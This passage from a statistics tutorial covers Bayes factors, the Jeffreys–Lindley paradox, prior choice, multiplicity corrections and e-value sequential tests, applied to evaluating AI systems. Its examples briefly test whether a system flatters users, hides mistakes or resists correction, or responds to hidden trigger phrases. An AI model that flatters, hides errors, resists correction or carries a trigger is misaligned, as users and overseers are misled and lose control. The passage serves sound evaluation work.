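Etz, Haaf and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference and Testing Any Hypothesis You Can Specify*, work through the same proportion in a smaller sample. Their imaginary participant claims extrasensory perception and guesses 15 out of 25 two-way choices correctly. That result has a probability of 9.74% under the null hypothesis of pure guessing and 12.57% under an accuracy of exactly 53%, which is just enough to cancel the house advantage at roulette. The Bayes factor is therefore 1.3 in favor of the 53% alternative. It falls to 0.66 if all accuracies above one half are equally probable under the alternative, and to 0.40 if all accuracies from 0 to 1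 are equally probable. But no result from 25 guesses could separate 50% from 53% by more than a factor of 4.7, so testing a precise alternative this close to the null needs far more data.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Suppose the system makes 10,000 choices and picks the first option 5,100 times. Under the null, the count has a standard deviation of 50, so z is 2, as it was for 60 picks in 100. The p-value is again about 0.05, and the best score over all rates is 7.4. Under the uniform prior, every count from 0 to 10,000 has probability 1/10,001, or 0.00010, while the null gives 5,100 picks a probability of 0.00108. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.09, and the data favour the null by about 11 to 1.

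For large n, the best score is exp(z²/2) and the standard error is 0.5/√n, so the volume approximation from the previous section puts the Bayes factor under the uniform prior at

B ≈ 1.25 × exp(z²/2) / √n

With z fixed at 2, the Bayes factor shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the best score does not change:

| Choices | Picks of the first option | Best score | Bayes factor, uniform prior | Probability of the null at even prior odds | z needed for a Bayes factor of 1 |
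|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 7.5 | 0.91 | 52% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 7.4 | 0.093 | 92% | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 7.4 | 0.0093 | 99% | 3.7 |

The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox is that, for any fixed p-value and almost any prior on the alternative, a large enough sample turns a "significant" result into strong support for the null. The statistician Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957, but Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, show that Jeffreys had derived it by 1935 and returned to it repeatedly. By their account, Jeffreys explained that as the sample grows, fewer rates remain compatible with the data, so more of the alternative's prior weight sits on rates that predict the data poorly. He called the resulting penalty an allowance for selection.

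He also compared two coincidences. Under the null, a count at least 100 away from 5,000 has a probability of about 5%. Under the uniform prior, a count within 100 of 5,000 has a probability of 2%. Jeffreys's rule was that "in each case we adopt the less remarkable coincidence".

The statistician Jack Good made an argument that needs no prior. Someone who trusts p-values is asked to name any specific bias for a coin, such as a heads rate of 0.57. In Wagenmakers and Ly's version, the coin then lands heads 8,517 times in 16,700 tosses, a rate of 0.51, which gives a p-value just under 0.01 against the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But 0.51 is much closer to 0.5 than to 0.57, and the likelihood ratio favours the fair coin over the named bias by a factor of more than 10⁵¹. For any bias the person names, a result with the same p-value favours the fair coin if the series of tosses is long enough.

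Statisticians still disagree about whether this counts against p-values or against Bayes factors. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) reports José Bernardo's objection that the Bayesian test will wrongly accept the null if the true value lies within a standard error or two of the null value. This would apply to a system with a true rate of 0.51 after 10,000 choices. More data would correct the error, since after 100,000 choices at that rate, z would typically be about 6.3 and the Bayes factor about two million against the null. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) concludes more generally that Bayesian reasoning can be useful under some conditions and stretched too far under others.

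Another objection is that the null of exactly 0.5 was never credible. Cousins quotes Joseph Kadane, who had spent some fifteen years looking for a null hypothesis he could seriously believe and had found only one, in a test of an astrologer. Cousins replies that particle physicists do believe many of their null hypotheses. An evaluator may well doubt that any AI system chooses between two options exactly half the time. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the paradox to testing a sharp value instead of a small range of acceptable values, and *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that an interval null lets the analyst use a single prior throughout.

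Suppose the null in the example with 5,100 picks is any rate from 0.495 to 0.505 and the alternative is any other rate, each with uniform density. The Bayes factor for the alternative is then 0.054, lower than before. This fits Wagenmakers and Ly's claim that the paradox doesn't require a sharp null, only a null with its weight closer to zero effect than the alternative's. At even prior odds, the alternative has a posterior probability of 5%. But a single uniform prior over all rates gives the interval a prior probability of 1%, so the prior odds are 99 to 1 for the alternative and its posterior probability is 84%. The Bayes factor is the same in both analyses, so the difference comes entirely from the prior odds.

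### Bartlett's ever wider priors

Lindley's formula left out the width of the prior. Maurice Bartlett corrected this in the same year and pointed out a consequence. With the alternative on top, Cousins's general form of the Bayes factor is

B ∝ (σ/τ) × exp(z²/2)

where σ is the standard error and τ is the width of the prior. Doubling τ halves the Bayes factor even if the extra range contains nothing that anyone believes in. As τ grows without limit, support for the null becomes infinite for any data whatever, which Bartlett called a "silly answer". Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, describe the same limit in terms of the prior's variance.

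Example A hides the problem because a rate must lie between 0 and 1. Many statistical models instead use the log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), which can take any value. A uniform prior on log-odds from −3 to 3 covers rates from about 0.05 to 0.95 and gives a Bayes factor of 0.64 for the 60 picks. From −10 to 10 the Bayes factor is 0.19, and from −100 to 100 it is 0.019. The widest prior puts 97% of its probability on rates within 0.05 of 0 or 1, though an analyst might choose it to avoid favouring any value.

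A prior with infinite width is called improper because its total weight is not 1. Analysts often use such priors to estimate a parameter, since the undefined normalizing constant cancels. When only one of two models has the parameter, the constant remains in the Bayes factor and makes it arbitrary. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, treats this difficulty as one of the paradox's two meanings, alongside the conflict between Bayes factors and p-values.

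Bartlett suggested narrowing the prior in proportion to 1/√n, on the grounds that people collect large samples when they expect small effects. A uniform prior from 0.5 to 0.52 gives a Bayes factor of 4.4 for 5,100 picks in 10,000, the same as the prior from 0.5 to 0.7 gave for 60 picks in 100. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) reaches a similar result from priors that represent complete indifference to the sample size.

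Wagenmakers and Ly object that if the alternative moves closer to the null as the sample grows, the data can never decisively favor the null. They add that samples are often large for reasons unrelated to the expected effect, such as funding or easy data collection. The second objection applies to many AI evaluations, where collecting another thousand choices may cost very little. If an evaluator collects 10,000 choices only because they are cheap, the sample size is not evidence of how strong a preference to expect.

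### A grid of alternatives is a prior

Equal weights on a grid are still a prior, because each decision about where to put the points moves weight from some rates to others. The intervals above show the effect of the grid's range, but three other features of the grid also matter.

The spacing of the grid matters most when the data are precise. At 10,000 choices the standard error is 0.005, a tenth of the distance between neighbouring rates on the nineteen-point grid. If 5,100 of those choices are picks, the observed rate is 0.51, and the grid has no rate between 0.5 and 0.55 to represent such a slight preference. The likelihood ratio of 0.55 to the null is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, and every other rate except 0.5 has a lower ratio. The highest ratio on the grid is therefore 1, at 0.5, which is a copy of the null. Without that copy, the equal-weight Bayes factor falls below 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 0.09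 for the uniform prior. Some quantities do have gaps between their possible values, as in Good's example of a bag of exactly 1,000 balls, where the closest alternative to 500 white balls is 501. For unknown rates the gaps are artificial, and a spacing of no more than about one standard error avoids the problem.

When all hypotheses get equal weight, adding near-duplicates increases the total prior weight on the region where they cluster. Suppose the evaluator refines the grid in Example A by adding the rates 0.58, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.62. The best score stays at 7.49, but the equal-weight Bayes factor rises from 0.96 to 2.0, because five of the twenty-three points now lie close to the observed rate. If the evaluator chose these points after seeing the data, the error guarantee for Bayes factors no longer holds. Weighting each point by the width of the interval it represents lowers the Bayes factor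 to 1.0. Phrases have no such widths, so if ten of the fifty phrases in Example B are spellings of one phrase, the evaluator has to decide whether giving that phrase a fifth of the weight is justified.

The Bayes factor also depends on the scale on which the grid is evenly spaced. Nineteen points from 0.05 to 0.95, spaced evenly in log-odds instead of in rates, give a Bayes factor of 0.62. The end points and the number of alternatives are the same, but the points are now denser near the extremes, and the gap next to 0.5 widens from 0.05 to 0.08. "Equal weights" is therefore not well defined until the evaluator specifies the scale.

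### Irrelevant alternatives

The posterior odds of one alternative against the null can also depend on how many poorly fitting alternatives are included with it. In Example A, let the null and the grid as a whole have even prior odds, with the grid's share split equally among its rates. If the grid has seven rates, the rate 0.6 has posterior odds of 7.49/7, or 1.07, and is more probable than the null. Adding an eighth rate that the data rule out lowers the odds for the rate 0.6 to 7.49/8, or 0.94, which makes the null more probable.

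*The dependence of routine Bayesian model selection methods on irrelevant alternatives* (Zwiernik and Smith, 2012) discusses a principle that rules out such reversals. If one model beats another, adding models worse than the winner should not change their order. Bayes factors satisfy the principle if the analyst sets each model's parameter prior and prior odds without reference to the other models. Equal weights on a grid violate it by design, because they correct for the search by dividing a fixed total among more alternatives.

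Zwiernik and Smith's own example is harder to defend, because the Bayes factor differs between models that no data could tell apart. They test whether two yes-or-no variables are related in a table of 44 cases, for which Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.012. One model connects the variables directly, another puts an unobserved yes-or-no variable between them, and a longer chain has two. All the chains allow exactly the same probabilities for the observed table. Yet with standard software priors, matched across the models, the Bayes factor for a relation is 11.47 with no hidden variable, 6.27 with one and 2.13 with two, and it tends to 0 as the chain lengthens. In the model with one hidden variable, a prior that strongly favours one value of that variable lowers the Bayes factor from 6.27 to 2.68.

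Each link has its own uniform prior, and a strong relation between the two ends requires every link to be strong. A longer chain therefore has less prior weight on strong relations, even if nobody intended this. An evaluator who models an unobserved goal between a prompt and a system's choice adds a hidden variable of the same kind. Zwiernik and Smith suggest averaging over the number of hidden variables where that number has a real meaning, or checking in advance how each version would respond to different data, though they doubt that averaging is always available.

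### The prior implied by BIC

The Bayesian information criterion appears to avoid the problem, since it asks for no prior. For a model with k free parameters, maximum likelihood L̂ and n observations, the score is

ln L̂ − (k/2) ln n

(Many programs report this multiplied by −2.) The null in Example A has no free parameter and the alternative has one, so the difference in scores is the log of the best score minus half the log of n. Converted to a Bayes factor, this is

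best score / √n = 7.49/10 = 0.75

The formula comes from the Laplace approximation, the general form of the volume approximation used above. With g(r̂) for the prior density at the best-fitting rate r̂ and s for the standard deviation of a single observation, the approximation is

B ≈ best score × √(2π) × (s/√n) × g(r̂)

BIC drops everything that does not grow with n, which leaves the best score divided by √n. This amounts to assuming that the remaining factors multiply to 1, so g(r̂) = 1/(√(2π)s), the density at the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. BIC therefore implies a unit-information prior, which carries about as much information as one observation. For a rate near one half, s is about 0.5 and the implied density is 0.8, compared with 1 for the uniform prior. This is why BIC gives 0.75 where the uniform prior gives 0.91. Taken literally, a normal prior with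 mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 puts nearly a third of its weight on rates below 0 or above 1.

The formula also depends on what counts as one observation. If the evaluator groups the 100 choices into ten batches and calls each batch an observation, the likelihood does not change, but BIC's Bayes factor becomes 7.49/√10, or 2.4. Cousins notes that Adrian Raftery, who recommends BIC, acknowledged this ambiguity, and that a physics experiment may have no natural n.

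BIC's approximation can fail in models with hidden variables. If the null is true, many combinations of hidden parameters fit equally well, so the likelihood has no single peak. Zwiernik and Smith show that, for a chain with k hidden variables, the leading part of the log Bayes factor in favour of a true null is ½ ln n − k ln ln n, whereas BIC gives ½ ln n. For 1,000 observations and one hidden variable, these are about 1.5 and 3.5.

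### Prior odds over many questions

Example B has one question with fifty possible answers. But evaluators often ask many separate questions, such as whether a system flatters users, hides mistakes or resists correction, and any number of the answers could be yes. Averaging inside each alternative does not correct for the number of questions. The correction has to come from the prior odds, because the Bayes factor between two fixed models stays the same however many other models the analyst considers, as Scott and Berger (2010) stress in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*.

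Suppose the evaluator tests 20 behaviours and thinks it an even bet that the system shows none of them. If the behaviours are independent, the prior probability q of each null satisfies

q²⁰ = 0.5, so q = 0.5^(1/20) = 0.966

With 20 behaviours, the prior odds against each are 0.966/0.034, or about 28 to 1, so a Bayes factor of 28 is needed to reach even odds. The required factor is 72 for 50 behaviours and roughly 1.44 × K for K behaviours. Westfall, Johnson and Utts (1997), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Bonferroni Adjustment*, identified conditions under which posterior probabilities with this kind of prior roughly match Bonferroni-adjusted p-values. The calculation assumes that the behaviours are independent. If the 20 behaviours had a single cause and were either all present or all absent, each null would start at 0.5 and need no adjustment.

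A more common choice gives every behaviour a prior probability of one half, independently of the others. This is less neutral than it seems, because it assumes that the system shows about ten of the 20 behaviours, give or take two or three, and makes the probability that all 20 nulls hold 1 in 1,048,576. For m questions, Scott and Berger give the expected number of real effects as m/2, with a standard deviation of √m/2. Under this prior, testing more behaviours never raises the evidence needed to accept any one of them.

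Scott and Berger's alternative is to treat the proportion of real effects as unknown, with a uniform prior, and to learn it from all the results together. A particular set of k real effects among m candidates then has the prior probability

1 / [(m + 1) × C(m, k)]

With 20 behaviours, the prior probability that none is present is 1/21, and the probability that only one particular behaviour is present is 1/420, a penalty of 20 to 1. Each behaviour on its own still has a prior probability of one half. But if the other 19 are clearly absent, the probability of the twentieth falls to 1/21, by the same formula used earlier to forecast the next choice from previous ones. If ten of the other 19 are clearly present, the probability is 11/21 and there is no penalty. Scott and Berger's 2006 paper on multiple testing explains the intuition that the estimated proportion of real effects moves towards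 zero as null results accumulate.

| Prior for 20 behaviours | Probability that all nulls hold | Prior odds against one behaviour when the others are absent | Its posterior probability after a Bayes factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one half, fixed | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 to 1 | 91% |
| Proportion learned from the data | 1 in 21 | 20 to 1 | 33% |
| Even odds that all nulls hold | 1 in 2 | 28 to 1 | 26% |

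In a simulation, Scott and Berger mixed ten real effects with 1, 10, 40 or 90 variables of pure noise. When they fixed the prior probability of inclusion at one half, 0, 2, 5 and 10 noise variables, respectively, had a posterior probability above 50%. When they learned this probability from the data, the counts were 0, 1, 0 and 0. The correction also made real effects harder to detect. One of moderate size had a posterior probability of 89% with a single noise variable but 5% with 90.

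How the analyst learns the proportion matters too. A popular shortcut, called empirical Bayes, plugs in the single proportion that makes the data most probable. Scott and Berger prove that if the model with no effects has the highest marginal likelihood, even by a little, the shortcut assigns it a probability of 1. The same happens with the model that includes every effect. Averaging over the proportion avoids this false certainty. (Hierarchical models, which also estimate the sizes of the effects together, extend the idea.)

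In *Plausibility vs. probability, prior distributions, and the garden of forking paths*, Gelman (2016) argues informally that a plausible outcome can still be improbable. The sequence 1, 4, 3, 6 is a plausible result of four rolls of a die, but its probability is 1 in 1,296. A psychologist could likewise list 1,296 plausible effects of some treatment, each depending on a different trait of the participants, but they could not all be large. A convincing story about one behaviour is therefore a weak reason to give that behaviour even odds.

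### Informative priors, default priors and sensitivity analysis

Since no prior is neutral, evaluators have to defend the one they use. Etz and colleagues argue for informative priors, which state in advance what the suspected effect would look like. They consider the prior part of the hypothesis and think it deserves the same care. The usual objection is that informed people disagree about which prior to use. *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010) observes that, once Bartlett's correction is in place, two Bayesians "could strongly disagree with each other" about the same data. This happens in Example A, where the Bayes factor is 4.4 for the mild preference and 0.05 for the strong one.

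Thinking carefully about the effect also does not protect against a careless assumption elsewhere. In *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, Navarro compares a law that holds without exception with an alternative that allows any success rate. A single failure gives the law a likelihood of zero, so it is rejected with certainty however many successes there were. Suppose a system refuses a forbidden request in 999 tests and seems to comply in one. The alternative gives that exact record a probability of about one in a million, while the law gives it a probability of zero. A version of the law that allowed for one grading error per thousand tests would be favored over the same alternative by about 370 to 1.

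Default priors offer a common standard, which lets readers compare Bayes factors across studies and leaves the analyst less room to choose a convenient prior. Jeffreys set the width of his default prior by the uncertainty of a single measurement, because nothing else in the problem supplied a scale. Cousins sees no reason to find this appealing, since an instrument's precision is no guide to the likely size of an effect. Different defaults also give different results. For the 60 picks, the Bayes factor is 0.91 with the uniform prior, 0.75 with BIC, and 0.60 with the prior from Jeffreys's general rule for estimating a rate. These values differ little, and all lean towards the null. However, all three defaults have the weakness of spreading weight over strong preferences that the evaluator may never have suspected.

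Sensitivity analysis reports the Bayes factor under a range of priors, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice. For uniform priors that start at 0.5 and end anywhere from 0.6 to 1, the Bayes factor for 60 picks lies between 1.8 and 5.1. People whose priors fall in that range can agree that the data favour a preference for the first option, but not strongly. However, the range is also a choice. By Bartlett's argument, wide enough priors push the lower end of the reported Bayes factors towards zero for any data, so that end is uninformative when the range of priors is very broad. An evaluator who tries many priors and reports only the 5.1 is again reporting a best score, this time from a search over priors. The analysis helps if the evaluator fixes the range beforehand, gives a reason for it and publishes all the results.

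### The false confidence theorem

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) defines "false confidence" in a narrower, technical sense. Its theorem applies to any posterior distribution with a continuous density. Whatever the true parameter value, there is some false proposition about the parameter, meaning a set of values of non-zero size that excludes the true one, to which the posterior gives at least 99% probability in at least 95% of samples. The same holds for other high levels of probability and frequency.

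Example A illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the true rate is 0.6 and the evaluator uses the uniform prior. The proposition that the rate lies outside the interval from 0.5995 to 0.6005 is then false. Whatever the count, the posterior density in that interval is at most about 8.2, so the interval has a probability of at most about 0.8%. The false proposition therefore has a probability above 99% in every possible sample.

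Balch and his colleagues were worried about a real proposition of this kind, that two satellites will not collide. When the tracking data are poor, the posterior spreads over a large region, and the small part where the satellites would collide has little probability. Worse data can therefore make the satellites look safer.

False confidence after a search through alternatives is a different failure from the one the theorem describes. In a search, the evaluator can report strong support for an alternative when the null is true because the best score replaced an average or the prior odds ignored the number of questions. The theorem requires no search and holds for every prior that leaves the posterior continuous, so better weights do not remove the problem. It does not apply directly to a test that gives the null value its own probability, but the two failures can coincide if the evaluator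 drops that probability. With a single uniform prior and 100 choices, the posterior probability that the rate differs from one half by more than 0.0005 is above 99% for every possible count, even when the system has no preference.

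## Sequential tests that keep their error guarantees

An evaluator can also search over the number of observations. Suppose the evaluator in Example A checks the p-value after every choice and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. If the null is true and nothing limits the number of choices, this will eventually happen with probability one, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. The best score over all rates has the same weakness because it rises with the size of z, which will eventually exceed any level even under the null.

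Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. Tests that use e-values keep their error guarantees under optional stopping.

### E-values as bets

An e-value is a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. If the null leaves a parameter open, this bound must hold at every value the null allows. By Markov's inequality, when the null is true, the score is 20 or more at most 5% of the time.

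The likelihood ratio for the rate 0.6 in Example A is an e-value, and it can be read as the result of a series of bets. The evaluator starts with 1 unit of money and, before each choice, stakes a fifth of the current total on the first option at even odds. A pick of the first option multiplies the money by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and a pick of the other option multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under the null both picks are equally probable, so the average factor is exactly 1, and so is the average product of 100 such factors. If the first option is picked 60 times in 100 choices, the evaluator ends with 7.49, which equals the likelihood ratio. The same argument works for any rate r, because the two factors are then 2r and 2 − 2r, which average to 1.

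The evaluator bets on the whole grid by splitting the money into nineteen accounts, one for each rate. No account gains on average under the null, so the total doesn't either, whatever the split. The shares are the parameter prior, and the total is the Bayes factor. Any prior-weighted average of likelihood ratios against a simple null is therefore an e-value, provided the evaluator chose the weights in advance.

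The best score divided by K counts only the fullest of K equal accounts. It can't exceed the total, so it is also an e-value. The best score itself multiplies that account by K, as if all the money had been there from the start. In Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, the general rule is that multiplying an e-value by a number between 0 and 1 preserves the guarantee, while multiplying it by a larger number can break it. For Example A the figures are:

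| Score | Mean under the null | E-value? | Score for 60 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for the rate 0.6, named in advance | 1 | yes | 7.49 |
| Equal-weight average of 19 ratios | 1 | yes | 0.96 |
| Best score divided by 19 | 0.49 | yes | 0.39 |
| Best score | 9.3 | no | 7.49 |

Dividing by 19 is stricter than necessary in this example, because neighbouring rates overlap. Dividing the best score by 9.3 also gives an e-value, which is 0.80 for 60 picks, but 9.3 is the right divisor only for a test of exactly 100 choices. Polson and colleagues show that scores normalised this way are not generally valid under optional stopping, because the divisor depends on the final sample size. Dividing by 19 remains valid under optional stopping because the fullest account never holds more than the total at any point.

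### Ville's inequality

Now let the evaluator update the score after every choice, and write Eₜ for its value after t choices. If the score is an e-value at whatever moment the evaluator stops, the sequence is called an e-process. For such a sequence, Ville's inequality states that

P₀(Eₜ ≥ c at any time t) ≤ 1/c

Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single time chosen in advance, and Ville's inequality extends it to all times at once. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives a short proof for Bayes factors against a simple null. If the evaluator stops when the score first reaches c, or at the end of the data if it never does, the score at that moment still has a mean of at most 1 under the null, because choosing when to stop cannot raise the mean. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the score has reached c is then at most 1/c.

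With a threshold of 20, the evaluator can therefore check the score after every choice and announce a preference the first time it passes 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The evaluator doesn't need to fix a stopping rule in advance, and can stop when the budget runs out or extend a test that ended with a promising result. Suppose the evaluator specified the rate 0.6 in advance, has a score of 7.49 after 100 choices, and collects another 100. If the second 100 choices alone give a ratio of 3, the combined score is 7.49 × 3 ≈ 22.5, enough to reject the null at the 5% level. A fixed-sample test that ended with a p-value of 0.057 can't be extended in a comparable way.

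The evaluator still has to include all the data. If a score passes 20 and later falls to 4, the evaluator can reject the null at the 5% level, but the current e-value is 4, and only that value can be multiplied by later results. Using the peak as the current e-value would be another case of reporting the best score from a search, here a search over stopping times.

### How the prior affects the speed of a test

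Against a simple null, a poor choice of prior can't cause extra false alarms, but it can make a real effect much harder to find. If μ is the average amount by which one observation raises the log of the likelihood ratio when the alternative is true, Polson and colleagues show that the expected number of observations needed to reach a threshold c is approximately

ln c / μ

Suppose the system's true rate is 0.6. A bet on the rate r then grows by an average of

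0.6 × ln(2r) + 0.4 × ln(2 − 2r)

per choice on the log scale. With a threshold of 20, this gives the following:

| Bet | Average log growth per choice | Expected choices to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.55 | 0.0150 | about 200 |
| Rate 0.60 | 0.0201 | about 150 |
| Rate 0.65 | 0.0147 | about 200 |
| Rate 0.80 | −0.0845 | usually never reaches it |
| Equal weights on all 19 rates | rises towards 0.0201 | about 250 |

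Betting on a moderately wrong rate adds about fifty choices to the test. But a bet on 0.8 typically loses about 8% of its value with every choice, even though the null is false. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 32%, by Ville's inequality applied this time to a power of the ratio. The equal-weight average avoids this failure because one of its accounts is bet on the right rate. The evaluator needs about a hundred extra choices to make up for the money in the other accounts.

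In Example B, a named trigger that works should reach a ratio of 20 after about two-thirds of the data that the original test collected for each phrase. If the trigger is one of fifty phrases with equal weights and the other phrases' ratios are close to zero, its own ratio has to reach 1,000. That takes about one and a half times the original data for that phrase, or about twice the original data if there are 500 phrases. The data needed per phrase grows only with the logarithm of the number of phrases, although the evaluator also has to test the others. Giving half the weight to one suspected phrase would reduce the data needed for that phrase to about four-fifths of the original amount.

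Prior odds matter again when the evaluator chooses the threshold. Ville's inequality gives an error rate for every threshold but doesn't determine which one is best. In the decision rule of Polson and colleagues, the threshold is the prior odds against the alternative, multiplied by how many times worse a false alarm is than a miss. If the prior odds are 28 to 1 against, as they are for each of 20 independent behaviours, an evaluator who considers the two errors equally bad should use a threshold of 28, even though 20 is enough for a 5% error rate.

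### Power compared with a fixed-sample test

The main objection to these tests is that they have lower power than a fixed-sample test on the same data. In Example A, a one-sided test at the 5% level, run once after 100 choices, rejects the null at 59 picks or more. After the same 100 choices, the likelihood ratio for the rate 0.6 reaches 20 only at 63 picks or more. If the true rate is 0.6, the fixed-sample test has 62% power, while the sequential test has only about 41% by the hundredth choice, even though it can stop earlier.

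The number of observations a sequential test uses varies from run to run. For 80% power, the fixed-sample test needs about 155 choices. The sequential test needs a limit of about 220, but it often stops well before that. When the rate is 0.6, it uses about 130 choices on average. These figures for the sequential test are approximate because they treat the log of the ratio as a continuous random walk. When the null is true, the sequential test nearly always runs to the limit unless the evaluator gives up early.

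This reply depends on how well the evaluator can specify the alternative. A two-sided fixed-sample test needs about 195 choices for 80% power and doesn't require the evaluator to specify a rate. The equal-weight grid needs about 250 on average. With no limit on the number of choices, however, it would detect the preference almost every time, while the fixed-sample test misses it one time in five. A sequential test is clearly worth using when the evaluator has a specific alternative in mind or can't guarantee that nobody will look at the results early. The objection holds if the sample size really is fixed and the alternative is vague.

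Polson and colleagues add that a valid e-value may have no power. The constant 1, for example, is valid but never reaches the threshold of 20. Their formula for the expected sample size applies to likelihood ratios, and e-processes without that structure have no general guarantee of reaching the threshold quickly.

### When Bayes factors fail under optional stopping

Many Bayesians have claimed that optional stopping is never a problem for them. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that it is entirely appropriate to "collect data until a point has been proven or disproven". Hendriksen and colleagues find three different claims behind such statements:

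- The posterior odds are the same whatever rule the investigator used to stop.
- The odds are calibrated. Among samples with posterior odds of 10 to 1, the alternative is true ten times as often as the null.
- A true null rarely produces a large Bayes factor, even if the investigator looks after every observation.

The first two hold if the investigator fixes the priors before the test and, for calibration, if the parameters really vary as the priors assume. Whether the first is the right standard for evidence is a question about the likelihood principle, which the next section discusses. The third holds when the null is simple, but when the null is composite (made up of several distributions), it holds in general only on average, as noted earlier.

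When the null hypothesis includes an unknown rate, the mean of the Bayes factor can exceed 1, the limit for an e-value, at some values of that rate. Suppose an evaluator runs a system once with a suspected trigger and once without it, and records whether some behaviour appears. Under the null, both runs have the same unknown rate of the behaviour, with a uniform prior. Under the alternative, each run has its own rate, with a separate uniform prior. The Bayes factor is 1.5 if the two results differ and 0.75 if they agree. At a true common rate of one half, the results differ with 50% probability, so the mean Bayes factor is 1.125. At a rate of 0.1 the mean is 0.885, and averaged over all rates it is exactly 1. With many runs in each condition, the mean approaches 2 at a rate of one half and 0.4 at a rate of 0.1. At a rate of one half, Markov's inequality then guarantees only that at most 10%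 of tests reach a Bayes factor of 20, instead of 5%, even if the evaluator looks at the results only once, at the end.

Hendriksen and colleagues prove that the error bound holds for some composite nulls. In a t-test, the null fixes the mean but not the standard deviation σ. If both hypotheses have the prior 1/σ, multiplying all the measurements by a constant leaves the Bayes factor unchanged, and the bound holds for every value of σ. The stopping rule must also be unaffected by this rescaling. An investigator may stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but not when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20, because that sum depends on the units. For other nulls, statisticians have developed methods for choosing the null's prior to match the alternative, so that the bound holds throughout the null. The resulting priors can differ considerably from the usual defaults.

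The prior on the alternative can cause a separate calibration problem. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) starts from a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. Rouder generated 20,000 samples under each hypothesis, adding data to each sample until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. For samples from the alternative, he first drew the effect size from the prior. The posterior odds matched the proportions of samples from each hypothesis, and he concluded that optional stopping did no harm.

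De Heide and Grünwald repeated the exercise for a t-test with a common default prior, and the odds were again calibrated. Then they gave every sample from the alternative the same effect, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Calibration was slightly off with ten observations in each sample and much worse with optional stopping, where the odds in samples that stopped early were on average well above the true odds. The default prior gives some probability to very large effects, which would produce high odds quickly. If the real effect is always modest, samples from the alternative reach high odds early less often than the prior implies, so a larger share of the samples that do so come from the null.

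A calibration test arguably should use effects from the prior when the prior describes what the investigator expects, but De Heide and Grünwald say that hardly anyone believes a default prior in that sense. In an example about fertiliser, the default prior gives a probability of more than one in twenty that corn with an average height of 2 metres will grow to 8 metres. An evaluator who uses a default prior for convenience therefore can't rely on calibration after optional stopping. The error bound for a simple null still holds, because it does not depend on how large real effects are.

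Some default priors also depend on the data or the design, and then none of the three claims holds. Jeffreys's general rule gives one prior for a rate if the investigator fixes the number of trials, and a different one, with infinite total weight, if they wait for a fixed number of successes. Hendriksen and colleagues point out that a popular default method for two-by-two tables also uses priors that depend on the sampling plan, so the method no longer has a well-defined prior if the evaluator abandons the plan. This matters for trigger tests, which could use the method to compare how often a behaviour occurs with and without a phrase.

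### Adaptive audits of AI systems

Zhou and colleagues use e-processes to control an error rate in audits where the auditor chooses each test case in light of earlier results. The auditor looks for a failure mode, a subgroup of inputs on which the system's average score is below a target q. The null hypothesis is that none exists. In their experiments, a subgroup had to contain at least 5% of all inputs. At each step the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it at random, and multiplies a running e-value by the probability of the outcome at some lower accuracy, divided by its probability at q. For example, if q is 0.85 and the lower accuracy is 0.75, a wrong answer multiplies the e-value by 1.67 and a right answer by 0.88. Starting from 1, six wrong answers in a row would take it past 20.

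If the null is true, every subgroup has an accuracy of at least q, so the average factor is at most 1 whichever subgroup the auditor picks. The auditor can therefore search through any number of subgroups without correcting for their number, though each case from a subgroup with no problem tends to lower the score. A more flexible version of the test replaces the fixed lower accuracy with an estimate from the data. Unlike the rate used to compute a best score, this estimate uses only earlier cases, so the bet on the next case is still fair.

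Their main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers and, in most settings, lower accuracy in chemistry. They ran each setting 100 times with a limit of 250 cases and a 5% error level. No method reported a failure mode when there was none. An auditor who already knew where the failure was could detect it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who had to find it needed more but still did substantially better than auditors with pre-specified sampling plans. Those plans also used a likelihood-ratio e-process, so the comparison measures the benefit of choosing cases adaptively and doesn't address the objection about power.

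Zhou and colleagues also audited a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. On 81 notes, the pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor shifted its sampling toward the low-agreement categories and rejected the null hypothesis with fewer notes than pre-specified plans made without prior knowledge of those categories.

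An audit that finds no failure is harder to interpret than one that does. A second e-process tests the claim that the auditor's strategy would find a failure within a set budget, and the system passes if the test rejects that claim. Zhou and colleagues prove that no test of this claim can have more power than its error rate before the budget is used up. A pass also applies only to the strategy used. In the simulations, systems with a real failure mode often passed audits that used the weaker, pre-specified strategies.

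### Stopping for precision or cost

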